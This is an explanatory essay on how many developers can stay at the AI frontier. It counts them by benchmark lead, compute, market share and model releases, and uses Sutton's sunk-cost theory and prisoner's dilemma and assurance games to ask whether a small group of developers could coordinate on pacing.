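# How many developers can stay at the AI frontier, and why their number matters for coordination

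## The claim: a few leading developers, and an easier or harder agreement among them

Only a few organisations train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any system has reached at a given date. A frontier developer trains its own general models at that level, or within a stated distance of it. These developers compete for customers, researchers, capital and, above all, compute, the computing power used to train and run models.

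A common claim is that competition at the AI frontier will settle into a stable group of about five to seven developers, and that a group of that size will find it easier (some think harder) to agree on how fast to go and how much care to take. The claim combines two ideas. One is oligopoly, a market in which a few sellers are large enough that each must consider the others' choices. An airline with two rivals on a route has to do this, whereas a wheat farmer can ignore what any other single farmer does. The other is a race, in which each side develops as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise arrive first. The two don't have to occur together, since many oligopolies have little pressure to move quickly and a race can have many competitors.

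### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the claim is an argument with four premises:

1. Staying at the frontier costs so much that only a few organisations can pay.
2. The few that can pay will remain.
3. Outsiders cannot catch up.
4. The resulting number decides how well the developers can coordinate.

The first three are economic and concern costs, the survival of firms and the entry of new ones. The fourth is strategic. It concerns what a developer will do given what it expects the others to do, so facts about chip prices can't settle it. Each of the four can fail while the other three hold, but people often treat them as one, as if expensive enough training runs guaranteed a group of developers small enough to reach an agreement.

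Premise 1 would fail if training became cheap. It would also fail if money became plentiful enough, which gets less attention. Premise 2 could fail even if costs stayed high, because a frontier with room for five developers might still have different ones every other year. Premise 3 has a strong form, in which outsiders lack the means to catch up, and a weaker one, in which they could catch up but would lose money doing so. The weaker form wouldn't stop an entrant that isn't looking for a profit, such as a government. Premise 4 could be false even if the same six firms stayed at the frontier and no others joined them, because six developers that can't observe one another's training runs may do worse at restraint than twenty that can.

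### How the expected number has moved

As early as May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that many people would develop AI models but only a "relatively small number of providers" could make them at the true leading edge. He was answering Senator Cory Booker, who had asked whether corporate concentration in AI worried him (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Altman gave no figure, but GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for 'incredible scrutiny' of major AI tech companies* quotes his reason as "the resources required".

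A month later the word oligopoly appeared in the pitch of a company that was trying to enter the market. Smith and Lewin (2023), in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, published the memo that the new French firm had used to pitch investors. Under the heading "An oligopoly is shaping up", Mistral AI's *mistral.ai strategic memo* (2023) names two barriers to entry: the thousands of powerful machines that training requires, and the difficulty of assembling an experienced team. The founders believed they had already overcome the second. A start-up raising money has an interest in describing a market that is about to close but still has room for one more company, so the memo is weak evidence that the market was closing. It is better evidence of how cheap entry looked. The founders planned to reserve 1,536 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and they expected to need another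 200 million in late 2024 to surpass GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

Anthropic made a bolder claim in its pitch to investors, the strong form of premise 3. It told them that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to a commenter who quoted the pitch in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a 2024 forum discussion.

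In the same discussion, the essayist gwern sketched how a market of exactly two firms might last. Suppose two firms have the best models and further improvements in reserve, and a third considers spending $10 billion to overtake them. If it tries, the two incumbents cut their prices or release those improvements. The newcomer's model drops to third place, nobody has a reason to buy it, and the newcomer goes bankrupt. The third firm can foresee this, so it stays out. Gwern compared the pair to Intel and AMD in processors, and offered the scenario as a possibility while arguing about something else. Replies asked why there would be two firms rather than one, unless large customers deliberately keep a second supplier in business. They also asked whether Nvidia would be content with two buyers for its largest systems, when every government has a reason to want a model of its own.

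By June 2025, the guesses were based on hardware budgets. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026*, another forum post, named five companies that had frontier training compute and were trying to build human-level general AI: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. It put the cost of a frontier training system at $5–7 billion in 2024 (for 100,000 H100s, about 65 times as many as Mistral had planned to reserve) and $35–45 billion in 2026. It described only Google and OpenAI as looking certain to have the compute for 2026 and the other three as plausible, a qualification that people who repeat the figure of five tend to omit.

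The blogger tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, an essay from about the same period, questioned whether "a few" was a coherent forecast without a view of how the technology will develop. If larger training runs keep producing worthwhile gains, costs climb until even the big technology companies struggle to fund them, and most laboratories fail. If progress slows and depends on scattered research bets, each laboratory may find a niche, and the result is a comfortable oligopoly. If progress stops, freely available models catch up and the profit moves to whoever owns the popular product. By this reasoning, a stable group of half a dozen would result from a slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of both a stable group and a headlong race.

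In October 2025 the investor Elad Gil listed six finalists, according to TBPN Digest's *Elad Gil on AI market crystallization* (2025): the five companies from the June post, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top, plus Mistral. A month later Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reported a warning that even the smartest approach would fail without billions of dollars of infrastructure, and that promising start-ups might be acquired. Earlier, Palazzolo's *A New Wave of Foundation Model Developers Is Coming* had described venture capitalists who told her for months that it was too late for newcomers, then warmed to start-ups building other kinds of model.

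In early 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive compared the AI industry with cloud computing, which he said has "three, maybe four" players, and said he expected the same for AI. He argued that monopolies such as Facebook's come from network effects, while small groups of competitors come from very high costs of entry. A new cloud company must put up perhaps $100 billion and bet that it can match all the incumbents' skills, and if it succeeds, everyone's profit margins fall. This is the weaker form of premise 3. Amodei also raised the main objection to it, which is that if AI models learn to build AI models, the expertise could spread through the whole economy and leave no company with a protected position. He placed that possibility well after the arrival of extremely capable AI. He also seems to see drawbacks in a small group. Fortune (2026) reported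 in February that he was deeply uneasy about how quickly power had concentrated in AI companies.

During 2026 the number of leading developers fell, rose and fell again, depending on the source. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* named OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies setting the pace. In July *The Warring States Period*, an essay for investors, described a shift from a "perceived duopoly" to a "fluid oligopoly" after new models from SpaceX (which now develops Grok, formerly xAI's model) and Meta. It counted five credible American players and ten large laboratories worldwide, four of them Chinese and one French. Its author admitted underestimating "how aggressively global capital was willing to finance challengers". The essay attributed the shift to companies with other sources of cash being willing to pay for repeated attempts, rather than to lower barriers.

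In August the chip analyst Dylan Patel argued the reverse in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dylan Patel* (they are not related). He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40% to 50% in 2027. They earn more from each chip than anyone else, so they can outbid other buyers for the next one. If the trend continued, he expected the two companies to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028.

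The range "five to seven" has no identifiable author. It summarizes guesses like these and is higher than Amodei's. The guesses also count different things. The June 2025 post counted companies that could obtain a certain quantity of chips, Amodei counted firms that could stay profitable in a mature market, and the July 2026 essay counted credible competitors, including SpaceX, although it did not consider SpaceX's Grok 4.5 a true frontier model. Some of the change in the count therefore comes from different definitions, but some of it is real, and the group is not stable if an observer has to revise the count within a year.

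### Coordination, and why rivals may fail at it

Premise 4 is about coordination, meaning that developers limit their own conduct on the understanding that the others will do the same. They might delay a training run or a release, adopt common safety standards, or share information about accidents and dangerous test results. People at the Senate hearing disagreed about these options. Senator Josh Hawley asked about an open letter that had called for a six-month pause on systems beyond GPT-4. Altman rejected a fixed-length pause and wanted audits and safety tests that a model would have to pass. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he would rather hold back mass deployment than research.

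An agreement on prices, by contrast, moves money from customers to sellers, and competition law generally forbids it. An agreement to postpone a better model can look similar from outside, because it also spares the firms the expense of competing with that model.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard picture of why rivals fail to coordinate even when all of them would gain. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing and pacing, where pacing means developing below full speed so that safety work can keep up. The numbers below are invented and show only how good each outcome is for A (first) and B (second).

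| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, which faces the same payoffs. Both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by pacing. This can happen even if neither is reckless. A promise to pace doesn't help by itself, because a developer that breaks it while the other paces still gets 4.

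The 1 in the table, the outcome for a developer that holds back alone, has a plausible counterpart in the market. Dylan Patel said in the August interview that OpenAI had withheld its Astra model and stopped training for two weeks, and that Anthropic was also holding back its best model. Meanwhile, other companies' models became competitive again. He thought this could stall the two leaders' revenue per unit of computing power, and with it their ability to outbid everyone for chips. If he is right, the restraint that premise 4 is supposed to make possible weakens the leaders' hold on the market, which premises 2 and 3 assume.

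An older case is less clear. In the 2024 discussion, Gwern recalled coming away from an October 2022 conversation with Amodei with the understanding that Anthropic would build models at the frontier but release only second-best ones, to avoid feeding a race. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 as a new industry benchmark, some commenters saw a broken commitment. Others answered that the company had never made one in public, and that a newer version of GPT-4 still scored higher on most tests. The commenters couldn't settle the question, and a rival deciding whether to reciprocate would have been equally unable to tell whether there was any restraint to match.

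Whether AI development has the structure of the table is open to dispute. The table assumes that racing ahead of a cautious rival is worth more (4) than pacing together (3). Suppose instead that racing ahead makes a disaster so likely that it is worth only 2.5. Then a developer that expects the other to pace does best to pace as well, and would race only for fear that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Agreement is much easier in such a game, because reliable information about the other side can be enough. So two people who agree on the number of developers can still disagree about the prospects for an agreement if one of them thinks the danger is larger.

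An outside authority could also change the numbers. A penalty that takes 2 away from any developer that races makes pacing the better choice in every case. A small group is easier to oversee, as Altman told the Senate hearing: the fewer companies there are at the leading edge, the fewer the authorities have to watch closely. But Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, warned that companies would run circles around any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. A few very rich companies are better placed to do that than many poor ones. Booker dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "Nobody's pausing" because no body existed that could enforce one. Without such a body, the developers would have to hold one another to any restraint, and they could do so only by speeding up when a rival does or holding back when it holds back.

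## Who counts as a frontier developer, and how many there are now

Developers that want to hold one another to some restraint first need to know who the others are, but published lists disagree. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026), a guide for investors published in March, profiled a "Frontier Five" of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the data company Databricks and the research laboratory Safe Superintelligence. It left out Google because it covers private companies. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), published in October, described a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so only Anthropic and OpenAI are on both lists.

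People disagree mostly about how far behind the frontier a developer can be and still count, and how to measure that distance. Five reasonable definitions give between three and 47 frontier developers in late 2026.

### Having held the record

The strictest definition admits only developers whose model has at some point been the best in the world. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a convenient way to check this because it combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into a single scale. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The record has since passed between laboratories 12 times by the count of the website Globaia, but only among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November, with a score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

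So the count is three, and reaching it doesn't require choosing how close to the lead a developer must be. But it counts developers that have led in the past, so it would include one that led in 2023 and then shut down, and leave out one that was a week from taking the lead for the first time.

### Being close to the leader

A developer usually counts as frontier if its best model is nearly as good as the best one from any developer. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead with 59 (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). Soon afterwards Fable 5.2 overtook it with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). The table shows each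 developer's best model just before Fable 5.2, and how far each developer was from the top before and after.

| Developer | Best model and score | Points behind, before Fable 5.2 | Points behind, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | 0 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | 2 | 8 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full, 50 | 9 | 15 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 13 | 19 |
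| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash, 32 | 27 | 33 |
| Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.3, 32 | 27 | 33 |

Four developers were within ten points of the leader before Fable 5.2, and three were after it. Meta dropped out only because the leader's score rose. SpaceX, which makes Grok, isn't in the table, but only Anthropic and OpenAI scored above 50 in the October results, so SpaceX scored no higher than Meta. The DeepSeek and Zhipu models had the best scores among open-weight models, those whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. So no open-weight model from Mistral or the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi that Artificial Analysis had tested scored above 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't included in this comparison because Moonshot had not yet published its parameters.

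The scores also depend on how much computing a model may use on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 got 58 at its maximum setting and 35 at its lowest, a bigger gap than the one between Google and Moonshot. Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 second in November, but the blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 kept its lead only at the maximum setting, and that one setting lower "everyone is tied at 62".

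None of these figures can be compared with scores from earlier versions of the index, which used different tests. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5, and the change in tests probably explains most of that increase.

The top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a one-point gap equals a little under a month of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch's table of models up to June 2026 with a score of 161.3. At 14 points a year, Anthropic was about a week behind, Google a little over five months, and Meta just under six. The Chinese company Alibaba was seven months behind, Zhipu slightly more, Moonshot eight and a half, DeepSeek ten, and xAI ten and a half.

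A six-month limit therefore gives four developers, and a one-year limit gives at least nine. Getting "five to seven" requires a limit between seven and nine months. The seven then include three Chinese developers but not xAI, which isn't the group people usually mean when they use the phrase.

These lags are rough. Epoch's range of plausible scores for Google's best model in June ran from 152.5 to 163.0, so its upper end was above the central estimate for the leader. Epoch has also moved the index to a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) presents in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as better at stating uncertainty and comparing two models directly. Subtracting a score in the June table from Fable 5.2's 174 would mix different editions of the index.

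Who counts as a frontier developer can depend more on the measure than on the width of the band. On Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic first in March with 1,503, just ahead of xAI (1,495) and Google (1,494). OpenAI had 1,481, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. A model rated Δ points higher should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of the votes, which is 51% for Anthropic against xAI and 61% against DeepSeek. xAI ranked second by this measure, yet Epoch's table places the model it released a month later more than ten months behind. Both results could be right if voters like Grok's answers to ordinary questions but Grok does worse on difficult tests.

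Some counts use a fixed bar. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found that 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024, although OpenAI had been clearly ahead a little over a year earlier. Such a count grows every year as more developers pass the bar. It shows how fast an ability spreads, but the number of developers at the frontier could be shrinking at the same time.

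### Having the computing power

A developer needs the computing hardware before it can train the model, so a definition based on training compute can identify frontier developers earlier than one based on test scores. The June 2025 forum post that named five companies used the compute definition.

This definition is hard for outsiders to apply. Epoch estimates the number of arithmetic operations used to train some models: 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It labels the first two speculative. Among the models with an estimate, a threshold of 10²⁶ puts only xAI at the frontier. A threshold of 10²⁵ adds OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, and excludes DeepSeek by 3%. Epoch gives no estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the two models that led the June table, so a current count by this definition is guesswork.

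Compute is also a poor guide to results. If the estimates are right, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5 and scored about three points lower on Epoch's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. A large cluster of chips shows only that a developer could try to reach the frontier.

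### Having the customers

Competition authorities usually start from market shares. Their standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the squares of each firm's share, multiplied by 10,000.

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of n equal firms scores 10,000/n. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI therefore gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal firms that would produce the same index. Three firms with 60%, 30% and 10% of a market have an HHI of 4,600 and an effective number of only 2.2, because squaring gives the largest firm most of the weight.

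US antitrust authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares) is above 1,800, which corresponds to about 5.6 equal firms. Five equal AI developers would give an index of 2,000 and seven would give 1,429, so "five to seven" developers could mean a market on either side of the threshold.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for use of models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many developers' models. On 20 July the largest provider had 19% of use and no other reached 16%. The index was 1,149, equivalent to 8.7 equal firms. Akimitsu didn't square the shares of small providers, which are grouped together in the data, so the true effective number is 8.7 or less.

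The bigger problem is that OpenRouter suits customers who like to switch between models and doesn't count people who pay OpenAI directly for ChatGPT. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of the activity there, but their share of the industry's revenue is probably much lower. Akimitsu describes the figure as a proxy and a snapshot. Revenue shares would be a better measure, but the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* notes that data on market shares are difficult to obtain. Korinek and Vipra observed in 2024 that OpenAI had a significant lead in users and revenue even though several rivals' models were close substitutes for its own. Revenue is probably more concentrated than either test scores or OpenRouter traffic suggest.

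### Releasing any competitive model

The widest definition includes every developer that offers a language model worth comparing with others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 9 such developers in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453.

The OECD also has a narrower count, based on the best model available at each price. It calls the line through these models the AI Economic Frontier, and the number of developers with a model on it rose from two to eight in three years. Eight is close to the popular range, but the count can include a developer whose model is cheap and only modestly capable, as long as nobody offers a better one at that price. Even with 47 developers in its data, the OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic.

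### Twenty equal firms, or three

Akimitsu also reports a much lower index, around 490, for the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025. This is equivalent to a market with about 20 equal competitors (10,000/490 ≈ 20.4), and Akimitsu concludes that the model layer is competitive when measured by firm.

The index of 490 is based on each developer's share of model releases, not its share of sales, use or compute. The releases come from an Epoch database, which lists 164 "frontier models" for 2025, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American. If 20 organisations had each released eight models, the result would be about the same index. Each model counts equally, whether it set a record or trailed the leader by a year, and releasing the same system in four sizes could add four to a developer's total.

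This is why the field can look so open even though only three developers have ever held the capability record. An index based on how long each developer has held the record could not fall below 3,333, the value for three firms with equal shares. The figure of 490 is good evidence that many organisations can train and publish a large model, but it is no evidence of how many could take the lead.

The result also depends on the unit counted. When Akimitsu groups the same releases by country, the index for 2026 is 5,539, equivalent to 1.8 equal countries, though only 23 models had come out by July. Akimitsu's main argument, that chip and material suppliers are far more concentrated than developers, doesn't depend on the 490 figure.

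### Hard cases

xAI merged with SpaceX in February, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Hungarian outlet Bors' *A jövőt is megjósolhatja a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). Epoch's June table lists Grok under xAI, while Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) credits it to SpaceX, so a careless reader could count the same laboratory twice. The merger left the number unchanged, because SpaceX took the place of xAI. A merger of two companies that both had laboratories would have reduced it, as when Google combined Google Brain with DeepMind. What did change is who could sign an agreement on Grok's behalf. Three of the people who left after the merger have started a company of their own, so the laboratory that SpaceX owns isn't quite the one that xAI built. It still caught up quickly: in August, Axios reported, Grok 4.6 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the version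 of the Artificial Analysis index then in use.

A laboratory may also rent its computers from a company that trains competing models. Such a laboratory counts as a frontier developer by its scores, but perhaps not by its control of compute. The OECD warns that firms active at several levels of the industry can favour their own products, and that cloud providers can use their position to shut rivals out. A laboratory can also depend on another company for funding. Korinek and Vipra put Microsoft's funding of OpenAI at close to $14 billion by late 2024. This dependence matters for coordination because the laboratory can slow down whenever it likes, but it can't credibly threaten to speed up in response to a rival's cheating unless the company it depends on agrees.

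Unreleased models are harder to account for, because the frontier includes any system that exists, whereas public tables cover only those that outsiders could test. A model with a restricted release can still appear in the tables. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, and it has a score. But Epoch lists a Google DeepMind system for mathematicians as unreleased and gives it no score. When leaders hold back their best work, as Dylan Patel said OpenAI and Anthropic were doing in August, the tables understate their lead and make the frontier group look larger than it is. The tables also can't show whether a laboratory that does only research, as Rolfes describes Safe Superintelligence, is at the frontier or far behind it.

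Some developers lead in one domain. In the October results, Moonshot had the best score on one of the coding tests and Meta on one of the tests of office work. If a frontier developer is one with the top score on at least one of the nine tests, there are five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot. On GDPval-AA, which version 5 dropped, Artificial Analysis puts Meta and Moonshot within the margin of error of Anthropic's leading model. The top developers also specialise to some extent. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found OpenAI's model ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on mathematics and behind it on software.

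The word "general" in the definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that are good at only one thing. That makes sense if the concern is the overall pace of AI, but much less sense if it is one dangerous skill. Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, the Zhipu model that scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a controlled test at Epoch.

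### Which count suits which question

A regulator worried about attacks like those needs a fixed threshold set at the dangerous capability, and should expect the number of developers above it to keep growing. Market shares, preferably of revenue, suit questions about prices and mergers. Compute gives early warning of which developers might reach the frontier next. The list of past record-holders is useful for the narrower question of which developers have led the field.

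For an agreement to slow down, it is useful to define frontier developers by how many months they are behind the leaders, with a cutoff that depends on the length of the slowdown. If the leaders stop and everyone else continues at the frontier's usual speed, a developer six months behind catches up in six months. According to the June figures, OpenAI and Anthropic could have paused together for three months and still been ahead of everyone else at the end. A nine-month pause would have needed at least five more participants, three of them in China.

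## Why costs limit the number of developers

Costs limit how many developers can be near the frontier, and therefore how many can join a pause. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so each developer has to recover that cost from its own share of the market. As more developers enter, the shares shrink and the profit on each sale usually falls too, until the next developer to enter would lose money.

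### The break-even number

The usual formula for that point comes from *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a book by the economist John Sutton. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give it in its simplest form:

n = √(S/F)

S is total sales in the market, F is the fixed cost each firm must pay to take part, and n, rounded down, is the number of firms that can break even.

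The model behind it has n identical firms that each decide how much to sell. Customers spend the same total, S, whatever the price. If one firm sells 1% more, total output rises by 1/n of a percent, because the firm has 1/n of the market. The price falls by about as much, because total spending is fixed. The firm gains the profit on the extra units but loses revenue on all the others. It stops expanding when the two are equal, which happens when the profit margin (the price minus the cost of supplying one more unit) is 1/n of the price. So each firm has sales of S/n and keeps 1/n of that, or S/n². It avoids a loss if this amount is at least F.

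With five firms, each makes a fifth of the sales and keeps a fifth of that, which is 4% of S. With seven, each keeps about 2%, and with eight about 1.6%. The market therefore has room for five to seven firms if S/F is at least 25 and less than 64, meaning each firm's fixed cost is between about 1.6% and 4% of total customer spending. That range is fairly narrow, since a fixed cost of 7% leaves room for three firms and 1% leaves room for ten.

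Because of the square root, the market must grow fourfold relative to the fixed cost to support twice as many firms. The formula also provides a quick check on any proposed number of firms. When n firms just break even, the industry spends 1/n of its sales on fixed costs, so five firms would spend 20% and seven would spend 14%. An industry that spends half its sales on research and training can support two firms.

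### What the formula gives for 2026

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, cite a news report from March that OpenAI's revenue had passed $25 billion a year and that Anthropic was narrowing the gap. Doubling OpenAI's figure gives a rough estimate of $50 billion for annual sales across the market. Because sales have been growing quickly, the table below also includes a figure three times as large.

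The fixed cost is harder to estimate. Goldstein and Salib repeat a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. They also cite a long-run trend of spending on frontier training compute growing by a factor of 3.09 a year. At that rate, the computing power for one training run would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026. The June 2025 forum post estimates a cost of $35–45 billion for a whole frontier training system in 2026, which is roughly $10 billion a year over four years of use.

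| What counts as the fixed cost | Yearly cost per developer | Developers at $50 billion of sales | Developers at $150 billion of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run at the GPT-5 estimate | $1 billion | 7 | 12 |
| One training run on the long-run trend | $3.8 billion | 3 | 6 |
| A quarter of a training system | $10 billion | 2 | 3 |
| A whole training system every year | $40 billion | 1 | 1 |

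The answer ranges from one to twelve, depending mostly on what F includes. Counting only a single training run makes F too low, because, as Korinek and Vipra point out, such estimates usually leave out researchers' salaries and the trial runs before the final one. Counting a whole training system makes F too high, because developers can use the same chips to serve customers, and that part of the cost rises with sales. The true number is probably somewhere in the middle rows, but whether the formula gives five to seven depends on which row one chooses.

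Every row is also uncertain because developers build training systems to serve future customers. A developer that expects sales to grow ninefold over the life of its investment should put the larger figure into the formula, which triples the number of firms. If the growth then doesn't come, the market has three times as many developers as it can support.

Some developers don't need to break even on models because they have other businesses to fund them. Google's parent had passed $400 billion in annual revenue by early 2026, according to a report that Goldstein and Salib cite. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Korinek and Vipra note that it could give away its Llama models without undercutting that business. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the American security think tank CNAS, treats a company's internal use of AI, for example to target advertisements better, as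 one of four markets that developers are pursuing. S does not include income of this kind.

Investors can also cover losses for a long time. IPS Journal's *Less hype, more power?* gave market valuations of $850 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic in mid-2026. OpenAI's valuation was 34 times its yearly revenue in March. Investors who pay that much don't expect this year's sales to cover this year's training costs. The break-even number estimates how many developers could remain once investors want the business to pay for itself, but it is a poor guide to how many can exist before then.

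### When developers choose how much to spend

If F stayed the same, a growing market would support more and more developers. A hundredfold increase in sales would allow ten times as many. Sutton's main contribution was to explain why this often doesn't happen.

A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, and the technology largely determines what that plant costs. Economists call this an exogenous sunk cost because the firm can't get the money back and had little choice about how much to spend. Spending on research or advertising is an endogenous sunk cost because the firm chooses the amount. A better product can win customers across the whole market, so improvements are worth more in a larger market, and every firm has a reason to spend more as sales grow. F then rises with S, and √(S/F) may not rise at all. *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (Shaked and Sutton, 1987)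 develops the idea that, with certain technologies and tastes, an industry has to stay concentrated however large the economy becomes.

In Ford and Stern's example, growth in a small market brings in more firms and lowers prices. Beyond a critical size, the firms start competing on quality, and their spending rises so fast that the number of firms slowly falls. With the values they chose, the market holds a little over three firms at the critical size, and their equations imply that the number falls towards a limit of 2.6 as the market grows. Customers still gain, because quality improves faster than prices rise.

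How many firms are left depends on how steeply the cost rises with quality. Let γ (gamma) be the percentage by which the cost of quality rises when quality improves by 1%, so that doubling quality multiplies that cost by 2^γ. For a very large market, Ford and Stern's equations reduce to

(n − 1)²/n = γ/2

The example uses γ = 2, which gives the 2.6 firms. Five firms require a γ of at least 6.4, and an eighth can enter only when γ reaches 12.25. A market therefore holds five to seven firms when doubling quality multiplies the cost by between 84 and 4,900.

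Those numbers may be plausible for AI, though they would sound absurd for most products. Goldstein and Salib describe capability as a power law of training compute, in which doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. The equation gives three developers if a doubling takes ten times the spending, five if it takes 100 times, and six if it takes 1,000 times. Steep costs of improvement therefore help keep the group larger. Developers have less reason to outspend a rival when doing so buys only a slightly better model, and a developer with an ordinary budget can survive.

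This is the cost argument's best theoretical case for "five to seven", but it isn't a strong one. In Sutton's model, quality means whatever customers will pay for. Scaling laws relate training compute to performance, not to what customers will pay for. A company might pay ten times as much for a model that finishes a job as for one that reliably gets most of the way. A small technical improvement would then count as a large gain in quality, so γ would be much lower and fewer developers would survive.

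Sutton compared his theory with twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where the endogenous cost was mostly advertising. Chip manufacturing is closer to AI. The cost of building a leading factory has risen about a thousandfold since the early 1970s, according to tmychow. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make the advanced chips of the time, but only three could in 2020. The world bought far more chips in 2020, but the extra revenue paid for better factories instead of supporting more manufacturers.

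Korinek and Vipra see the same pressure in AI. They write that the number of developers that a market of a given size can support is "shrinking fast" because investment requirements are growing. Under the formula, if sales stood still while the cost of a training run rose by a factor of 3.09 a year, a market with room for seven developers would have room for three after one year, two after the second, and one after the third.

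Sales have also grown quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, and by Goldstein and Salib's figures, OpenAI alone was expected to take in more than $13 billion in 2025. That means the market at least doubled each year on average, though costs may still be growing faster. The number of developers depends on whether sales or costs rise faster, which Korinek and Vipra say is unclear.

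In about spring 2025, the blogger tmychow extrapolated from GPT-4 to a training run of about $19 billion in 2028. By this projection, customers would need to spend about $475 billion a year on AI models for five developers each to pay for one such run a year and break even, and about $930 billion for seven developers to do so. The projection also puts the cost of the data centre for a run of that size at $152–304 billion. Even the lower figure would use up all of Microsoft's cash reserves and a year of its free cash flow.

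### Identical, better and merely different products

Sutton's formula is based on a fairly gentle kind of competition, in which firms choose how much to sell and prices follow. In Bertrand competition, firms selling identical products compete directly on price. Each can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others, so they undercut one another until the price just covers the cost of supplying one more unit. That leaves nothing to pay for training. Two identical developers would both lose their fixed costs, and a second developer that foresaw this wouldn't enter, so the market would have room for only one.

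Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, studied markets where all customers agree which product is best but differ in how much they can spend. They found that price competition alone can cap the number of firms, even if fixed costs are tiny.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Two models cost nothing to run, and one is twice as good as the other. Buyers' budgets are spread evenly between $10 and $15, and a buyer's satisfaction is the quality of the model multiplied by the money left over. If the better model costs $5, the poorest buyer gets 2 × 5 = 10 from it, the same as the 1 × 10 from taking the worse model for free. Every other buyer prefers the better one. Its seller would earn less by charging more. At $5.50, for example, it would lose the fifth of buyers with budgets below $11. So the worse model makes no money at any price. If budgets ran from $10 to $30 instead,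 the seller of the better model would earn more by charging $7.50, even though it would lose the poorest quarter of buyers. The developer of the worse model could then make money by selling to them.

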